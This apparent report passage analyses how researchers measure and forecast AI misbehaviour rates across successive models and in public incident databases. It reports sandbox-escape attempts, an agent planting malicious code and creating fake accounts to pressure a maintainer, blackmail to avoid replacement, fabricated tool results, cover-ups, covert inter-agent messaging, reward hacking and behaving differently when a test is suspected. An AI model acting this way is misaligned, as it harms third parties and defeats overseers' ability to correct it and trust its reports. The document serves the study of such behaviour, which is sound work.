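This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response, too few for a useful estimate. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which measures misbehaviour in realistic conversations, also loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

A random procedure assembled each prompt from tokens supplied by a separate, smaller language model, so few of the prompts would resemble what a user might type. Replacing that smaller model with another changed some of the estimated probabilities by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as controlled measurements for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

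For still rarer events, the best estimation method depends on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Older methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for perfect safety. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a staged method with less bias, which usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that overestimated could perform better.

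Unlike extrapolation, direct measurement requires the tester to cause the failures. An endless response wastes some computing power, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test. For an agent that can reach real systems, extrapolating from near-failures may be the only acceptable option, despite its larger errors.

### Volume of use and capability

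Researchers can't assume that a forecast for one model holds for its successor. Suppose a second model has the same 1-in-1,000 query as the worked example, with a p of 0.0001, but its −ln p shrinks by a factor of only 1.2 for each tenfold increase in use. Its 1-in-100,000 query would have a p of about 0.0017, a tenth of the first model's. To learn how the curve changes with capability, researchers would need to refit it for each model using the same queries.

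Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models from only two families, and forecast accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with model size in either. Among the Gemma models, the worst underestimate was 55-fold for the smallest, 5-fold for the next and 246-fold for the largest. These numbers measure forecast error, so they don't show whether the larger models misbehaved more often.

Eshra and colleagues measured the behaviour itself in ten open models, using the same distribution of prompts for each. The probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.4% for Qwen3-14B and 7.2% for the newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B. Between two Nvidia models, it fell from 0.9% for Nemotron-Nano-9B to 0.13% for the newer and larger Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. The models in each pair differ in design and training as well as capability, so neither change can be attributed to capability alone.

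## Misbehaviour rates in successive deployed models

A company that keeps records of its models' conversations can measure how often each model misbehaves and compare that rate with its predecessor's. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for four of OpenAI's chat models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They also tested whether OpenAI could have forecast each new model's rates before its release.

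### Rates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the other models. A grading model checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and others were misaligned actions, such as inventing the result of a web search. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the rates apply to ordinary chat.

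The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for nine kinds of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues don't report a capability score with these rates, so release order has to serve as a proxy for capability.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
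| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Six rates, mostly for offensive text, ended higher than they began. Three rates, all for help with something dangerous or illegal, ended lower. The rate of hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled within about seven months. If capability rose with each release, this rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

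Rates of misaligned actions also moved in both directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies and fabricated facts from 268 to 322. Needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18, and false claims to be working in the background from 16 to 8.

### Forecasting the next model's rates

The researchers forecast a new model's misbehaviour rates by taking random conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. The forecast was the share of those replies that graders marked as misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

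OpenAI's standard evaluation instead uses challenging prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared the two methods in the 13 cases where both applied and the real misbehaviour rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the evaluation predicted no change. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

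Failure rates on hard prompts can still move in the opposite direction from rates in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell by 44%. A researcher who plotted the test failure rates against capability could conclude that a harm was increasing when it was becoming rarer.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some categories are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts roughly 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will therefore have a high correlation, including one that assumes each rate stays the same.

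The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. For false claims about tools, it forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000, close to the actual 207. For fabricated facts, it forecast a fall to 127 per 100,000, but the rate rose.

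The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-answer conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were now the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed that. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor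 of about 2.5. Calculator hacking therefore shows that a model's misbehaviour can depend heavily on the software around it, even when its capability is fixed.

In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only in the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings during these deployments, and users may have asked for different things. A researcher who had only one average per model would attribute any effects of these changes to the model itself.

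Estimating the rate of very rare failures would still require extrapolating from near-failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

### The same tests on successive Claude models

Models have few chances to break into systems during chat. For agents, the best series of misbehaviour rates comes from Anthropic, which ran the same tests on eight Claude models after discovering that some had attacked real systems. Its assessment, published on 9 September 2026, describes a simulated capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve secret data. The model could solve it only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, faking an identity or breaking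 into a third party's system. A separate test gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

Anthropic gives no capability scores with the results, but its model classes provide a rough order, from Sonnet through Opus to Mythos.

| Class | Model | Runs with severely harmful actions | Runs with attempted sandbox escapes |
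|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus | Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus | Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus | Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus | Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos | Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos | Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell with every new model in each class. Severely harmful actions show no such trend. With 150 runs, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences between models, though it could not explain Mythos 5's rate.

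The rate of harmful actions rose with capability from 12% in Sonnet 5 to 31% in Opus 5 and 82% in Mythos 5, much as a threshold model predicts, but Mythos 5.1 did not fit this pattern. Anthropic calls it the most capable of the eight models, yet its rate was about the same as Opus 5's. Reaching a certain level of capability therefore cannot by itself explain why Mythos 5's rate was so much higher.

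These rates describe how models behave once they are in a tempting situation. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in normal use, and the AI system that ran the tests tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages can't be converted into incidents per million tasks. The ranking of models also depends on the situation. Anthropic replayed real incidents from the moment before the harmful step and let different models take the next turn. Opus 5 held back every time when continuing Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never when continuing one from an unreleased research model.

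One possible cause of the differences is what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.0, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour when it trained those models, so it can't have trained them specifically to pass the test, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training lowered the score.

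Improvement on a well-known test is harder to interpret, because a developer can train away a known behaviour while others go unmeasured. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which it was about to be replaced, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic says newer models no longer do this. But in later case studies, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them.

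Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, also reported large improvements. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that card, gives destructive-action rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6 in coding sessions where researchers had already written the opening steps. In Anthropic's monitoring of actual use, Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Rates from provoked tests can therefore differ greatly from rates in actual use.

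Tests of sabotage show the opposite pattern. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case in which any of four models sabotaged AI safety research while working as a coding assistant. In later tests, the UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6, a difference that counts of spontaneous sabotage alone would have missed.

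### The Hugging Face attack

There is no rate for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the most severe incident the company has seen. The agents that broke in ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes hundreds of agents that coordinated on a message board.

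OpenAI's investigation found that the company had accidentally trained its models to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. The models had been leaving each other messages since May. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed much of their trouble on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible to complete honestly.

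Anthropic tested the role of training. It built a simplified simulation of the attack, with weaknesses so easy to exploit that the result would depend on a model's willingness rather than its skill. None of the eight Claude models in the table above attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored). That version attacked in 38% of runs.

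Opus 4.8 and its altered version began as the same model, so this comparison comes closer than any other here to changing training while holding capability fixed. The comparison doesn't prove what caused the real attack, which also required considerable skill. But it weakens the explanation IST raised, that the summer's incidents happened because developers had crossed a shared capability threshold. Eight models with quite different capabilities all had a rate of zero, and a change in training was enough to raise the rate.

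### The UK AI Security Institute's incident and its replays

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters in such tests to learn the limits of what they can do. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

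The worst case involved Mythos 5. After failing to find the secret data, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone pointed this out publicly, it edited its earlier messages. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The six other models took such actions in only one of their 79 combined runs, a run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate was clearly higher, but the other models had too few runs to rank against each other. They averaged about 13 runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would show no misbehaviour in 13 runs about a quarter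 of the time. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A count by model from that scan could show whether earlier models had lower rates or just fewer runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to study why Mythos 5 had attacked. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would cause harm. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said attacking would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real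 people*. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

Anthropic ran its own replays from a fixed point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, against 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than 21% because a replay begins after the model has already reached a point where an attack is likely. To get an incident rate, one would have to multiply a model's replay rate by its chance of reaching that point, which may also differ between models. The other models had to continue from steps that Mythos 5 had taken, which they might never have taken themselves.

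In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, its measured attack rate is:

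measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models both attack in 60% of runs when they suspect nothing and in 5% when they suspect a test. The older model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the newer one in 70%. The measured attack rate would fall from 54.5% for the older model to 21.5% for the newer one, although both would be equally dangerous in real use. Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test would help, but models don't always write down what they suspect.

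A model's suspicion that a scenario is fake can also raise its misbehaviour rate. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise with a severely harmful action, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to reach that conclusion. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its victims are imaginary, but hold back if it thinks researchers are judging its behaviour. Unless evaluators know which of these a model believes, they can't tell whether its test results are too high or too low. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says everything is simulated, particularly since Mythos 5's reasons for saying so were often invalid.

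Most tests are easy to recognise. A detector model used by Williams and colleagues classified 99–100% of GPT-5.2's transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of those from real conversations. Replies from deployment simulation were much closer to the real ones. Deployment simulation is harder with agents because it must also reproduce the files, websites and programs they use. The team tried it with about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's internal coding agent, using a language model to imitate the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, a detector mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

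### What the companies disclosed in September and October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many more unintended actions that autumn, but few of the counts came with a denominator.

| Disclosure | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 9 September | 4 incidents, in 7 runs | about 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI, around 16 September | 6 instances of concerning behaviour | none reported |
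| OpenAI, 25 September | 53 user images posted online | none reported |
| Axios report, 26 September | "tens of thousands" of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, not matched to the count |
| Anthropic, 9 October | four types of action, no total | none reported |

Anthropic's September figures show that the number of transcripts searched can mean little by itself. The company's July review had found about one incident per 47,000 runs, but it missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and logs from subordinate agents. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The apparent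 rate fell more than 2,500-fold in six weeks because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, and a similar attack was impossible in most of them.

OpenAI's six instances included models covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). OpenAI announced at the same time that it would now report such misalignment, so later disclosures partly reflect a new reporting policy. Within days, it confirmed that agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already revealed a breach of a government health statistics portal. He said the US cases showed there were "dozens" of instances of unauthorised access, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026).

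The much larger figure of "tens of thousands" comes from unnamed sources in Mills's report for Axios. It covers actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic, in internal tests and in the real world, at both companies. The count includes failed attempts, and some of the actions come from tests in which researchers were trying to make models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused harm. Anews, Mother Jones and Tom's Hardware all repeated the number from Axios, so they don't confirm it independently. Mother Jones also described the incidents as cases in which models "bypassed monitors and guardrails", although some of the attempts failed.

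Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. The rate for 30,000 incidents would be 10% if they came from 300,000 runs and 1% if they came from 3 million. The report also cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise complete. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so a count in the tens of thousands need not mean that models misbehave often.

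In October, Anthropic described cases in which Claude ran commands on a university's server, submitted real forms, got around limits on access to public data and used link shorteners to evade a restriction on its browsing tools. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times to catch rare behaviour. These repeated runs would help readers estimate a rate for any single task if Anthropic also published how many of them went wrong.

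The October cases include both exploits that require skill and accidents that a more competent model might avoid. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's software and used it to finish a calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest class, submitted forms by accident because it expected another confirmation page. It also sent an invented tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website.

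METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes one incident from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and 13 from the Mythos Preview card. This increase is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the list includes only incidents described in enough detail, and the counts therefore depend on how much Anthropic chose to write about each model. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but listed only those it considered most interesting.

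Delays in discovering and reporting these incidents also make them hard to plot over time. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, and Anthropic discovered the false police tip in late September, more than two months after Claude had sent it. The disclosures cluster in September and October, but the incidents go back at least to January.

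## Public incident counts and corrections for use and reporting

AI companies have the best records of what their models do, but they choose what to publish. Outsiders tracking incidents across companies mostly use two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both have grown quickly, but neither contains data on how much AI use and the reporting of AI failures grew over the same period. Without that data, the incident counts can't show whether AI has become more dangerous per use.

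### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as a harm or near harm that allegedly involves an AI system. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and other documents, mostly about cases they happened to read about, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct event. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database, and found that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the submissions.

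The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, but some incidents appear more than once. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a follow-up article a week later as a new incident. It also includes some articles about trends. The entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, for example, is about a British project's count of more than 300 incidents in July 2026, and the monitor's software classified that count as an incident.

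Many harms never reach either database, because somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and tell a journalist or someone else who will publish it. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco easily meets all these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where each victim loses a little and nobody investigates.

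Incident counts also depend on what interests the editors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database gained between May and July 2026. About 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched backwards through the local news. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 72 are dated 2026, and one is dated 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

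### What the yearly totals imply

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. This 55% rise is too large to be chance if incidents are independent. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in early 2026 and had recently averaged over 300, about ten times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Databases that cover much the same news can therefore differ tenfold because they collect and count incidents differently.

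Dividing the growth in recorded incidents by the growth in use and in the reporting rate gives the change in the incident rate. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and the reporting rate stayed constant, the result is:

(362 / 233) / 2 = 0.78

The incident rate would have fallen by 22%. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Growth in use | Change in incident rate, constant reporting | Change in incident rate, reporting rate up by half |
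|---|---|---|
| None | +55% | +4% |
| × 1.5 | +4% | −31% |
| × 2 | −22% | −48% |
| × 3 | −48% | −65% |

Nobody has measured how much use has grown across all the kinds of AI that the database covers. Mengesha and colleagues collected estimates that ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of users rose about 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, and incidents per user fell by about 40%. But ChatGPT users are a poor denominator for a database that also contains robotaxi crashes, wrongful arrests and fake celebrity adverts. People have also changed how they use AI, for example by letting agents work in their email accounts.

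The totals keep changing as editors add older cases. Researchers who used an earlier copy of the database found 215 incidents for 2024, compared with the AI Index's 233. Counts for recent years tend to be too low at first, so the rise from 2024 to 2025 may turn out to be larger than 55%.

The causes of recorded incidents have changed as well. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the cases in the AI Incident Database, shows that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if better models make fewer simple mistakes but are more useful to criminals.

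However, the number of such incidents can rise while their share falls. In the earlier copy of the database, the broad category of AI safety failures and limitations grew from 34 incidents in 2023 to 40 in 2024, but its share fell from 23% to 19% because malicious use grew much faster, from 39 incidents to 83. Shares don't require an estimate of total AI use, but they still depend on which uses are growing and which harms interest journalists. Both probably raised the share of deepfake scams.

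### A forecast of future counts

In January 2026, a group of researchers used the AI Incident Database to forecast yearly incident counts up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, which assumes that each year's count varies randomly around an expected value μ. In simplified form, their equation for year t is:

ln μ(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The logarithm of the expected count grows by b each year before 2021 and by b + c each year from 2021 onwards. The full model also allows some curvature and gives recent years more weight.

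This model is a hockey-stick curve on a logarithmic scale, with calendar year in place of dose. The researchers placed the bend at 2021 because they had seen the counts accelerate around then, so the model provides no independent evidence of a threshold. It also has no variable for capability, use or reporting, so the bend could have come from more capable AI systems, wider use or a few more people sending in articles. The researchers say one person had compiled half of the reports.

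The median forecast is 302 incidents in 2025, 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, or growth of about 45% a year. The 90% prediction interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. The researchers describe that range as a 6- to 11-fold increase, measured from their 2024 count of 215. Measured from their 2025 forecast, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

The Poisson model was tested by forecasting each of three past years from the years before it. It forecast 91 incidents for 2022 (the actual count was 98), 120 for 2023 (actual 149) and 204 for 2024 (actual 215). A simple baseline, which scaled up the average of the previous three years, was closer in 2022 and 2023 but 55 too low in 2024. The Poisson model had a smaller average error, 16 incidents compared with 26, only because of 2024.

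Even these results make the model look better than it is. The researchers chose the bend after seeing the whole series, and they adjusted the width of the prediction intervals until all three test years fell inside. They also constrained the forecasts so that the yearly total could not fall.

The 2025 count of 362 was 20% above the forecast, the fourth underestimate in a row. For 2026, the 148 entries added between May and July correspond to 592 a year, well above the forecast of 438. But if only about 60% of those entries concern events from 2026, as in the first 122, the pace is about 350 a year. Editors will keep adding 2026 cases long after the year ends, so it's too early to say which figure is closer to the final count.

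Even if the forecast is correct, we would learn little from it about the incident rate. If use grows by more than 45% a year and reporting stays constant, the number of incidents in the database could match the median forecast through 2030 while incidents per use fall.

### Counting posts about scheming

News reports rarely cover incidents as small as an AI agent deleting one programmer's files. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such cases on the social network X, where users often post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. Their government-funded project, the Loss of Control Observatory, belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

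They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers don't want. Their count also includes behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert. In one case, a coding agent blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

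The team collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI alongside signs of misbehaviour or shock and contained an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

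The scoring seems reasonable, but the total depends heavily on the cut-off. In a test on 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have removed almost three-quarters of them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an agent pursued a different goal or misunderstood its instructions.

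Incidents increased much faster than discussion of the subject.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

The lower two rows control for attention. Incidents grew 2.9 times as much as posts about scheming. If people had simply become more interested in AI misbehaviour, incidents and general discussion should have grown by similar amounts. Statistical tests also make chance an implausible explanation for the rise.

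This rules out the simplest version of the attention explanation, but others remain possible. Only about one in 500 of the posts screened in the first month was a credible incident. The rest included vague claims, jokes and ordinary errors. After a famous case, programmers might start to save and post better evidence while the number of jokes stays about the same. The reporting rate for incidents would then grow faster than the control.

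The control can also remove part of the real increase in incidents. If AI systems scheme more often, people will talk about it more, so the incidents will cause some of the 1.7-fold growth in discussion. The 2.9-fold growth that remains after dividing by that figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the growth in incidents.

The study does not control for how much agents were used. Even if the attention correction were perfect, the number of incidents per unit of work would have stayed constant if agents did 2.9 times as much work in the last month as in the first. Such growth is conceivable, because OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, and several new coding models came out during the study. To correct for use, Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which only the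 companies could supply.

The Observatory later recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). News of the attack on Hugging Face gave users an extra reason to look for misbehaviour that month and post about it. Judging how much this affected the count would require comparing the growth in incidents with the growth in general discussion between June and July.

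July's count was also not very different from those of earlier months. The Observatory had already found 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March. If incidents had kept growing at the winter rate, there would have been more than 1,500 in July. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count rose until March, fell to about half that level by June and then recovered. A steady increase in capability would not by itself cause this dip.

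The Observatory also reports that a growing proportion of its cases involve more serious deception or misalignment. Like the share of incidents due to weak capability, this proportion depends less on total use than a count does. It could still rise if users got bored with minor cases and stopped posting them.

### Checking the database against mandatory crash reports

For most harms, nobody knows how many incidents the public databases miss. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and disclose how many miles their cars drive autonomously. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to test whether the AI Incident Database shows the same changes in risk.

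The database contained 75 incidents with self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, while California had received 793 collision reports, mostly over a shorter period. The small sample was also a poor guide to changes in the full record, since the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it to 0.20 at most.

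Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowing an idea from the monitoring of epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a state in which incidents are rare and under control. The team assigned phases separately from the database and from the state's records, using the level and recent trend of each count. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was:

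κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months. This put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which never appeared in the state's records, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is a little more encouraging than the kappa, but much too weak to guide a regulator. The dates may also contain a mistake, since Abraham and colleagues count 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period of only 74 months.

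Incident counts in the AI Incident Database can even rise when collisions fall. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the level of self-driving incidents in the database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the database did not show the drop in Cruise's collisions.

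Abraham and colleagues think experts can learn more from the database by reading the individual reports. The team used them to identify Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, all of which changed how many self-driving cars were on the road. This is a sensible way to use the reports, but the team already knew this history. A fairer test would be to have experts interpret reports about an industry whose mandatory records they hadn't seen.

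Dividing the database's incidents by California's mileage gives 1.67 incidents per million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate declined over that period, but the decline could be due to chance (P = 0.27). The rate also includes incidents from several states but miles only from California.

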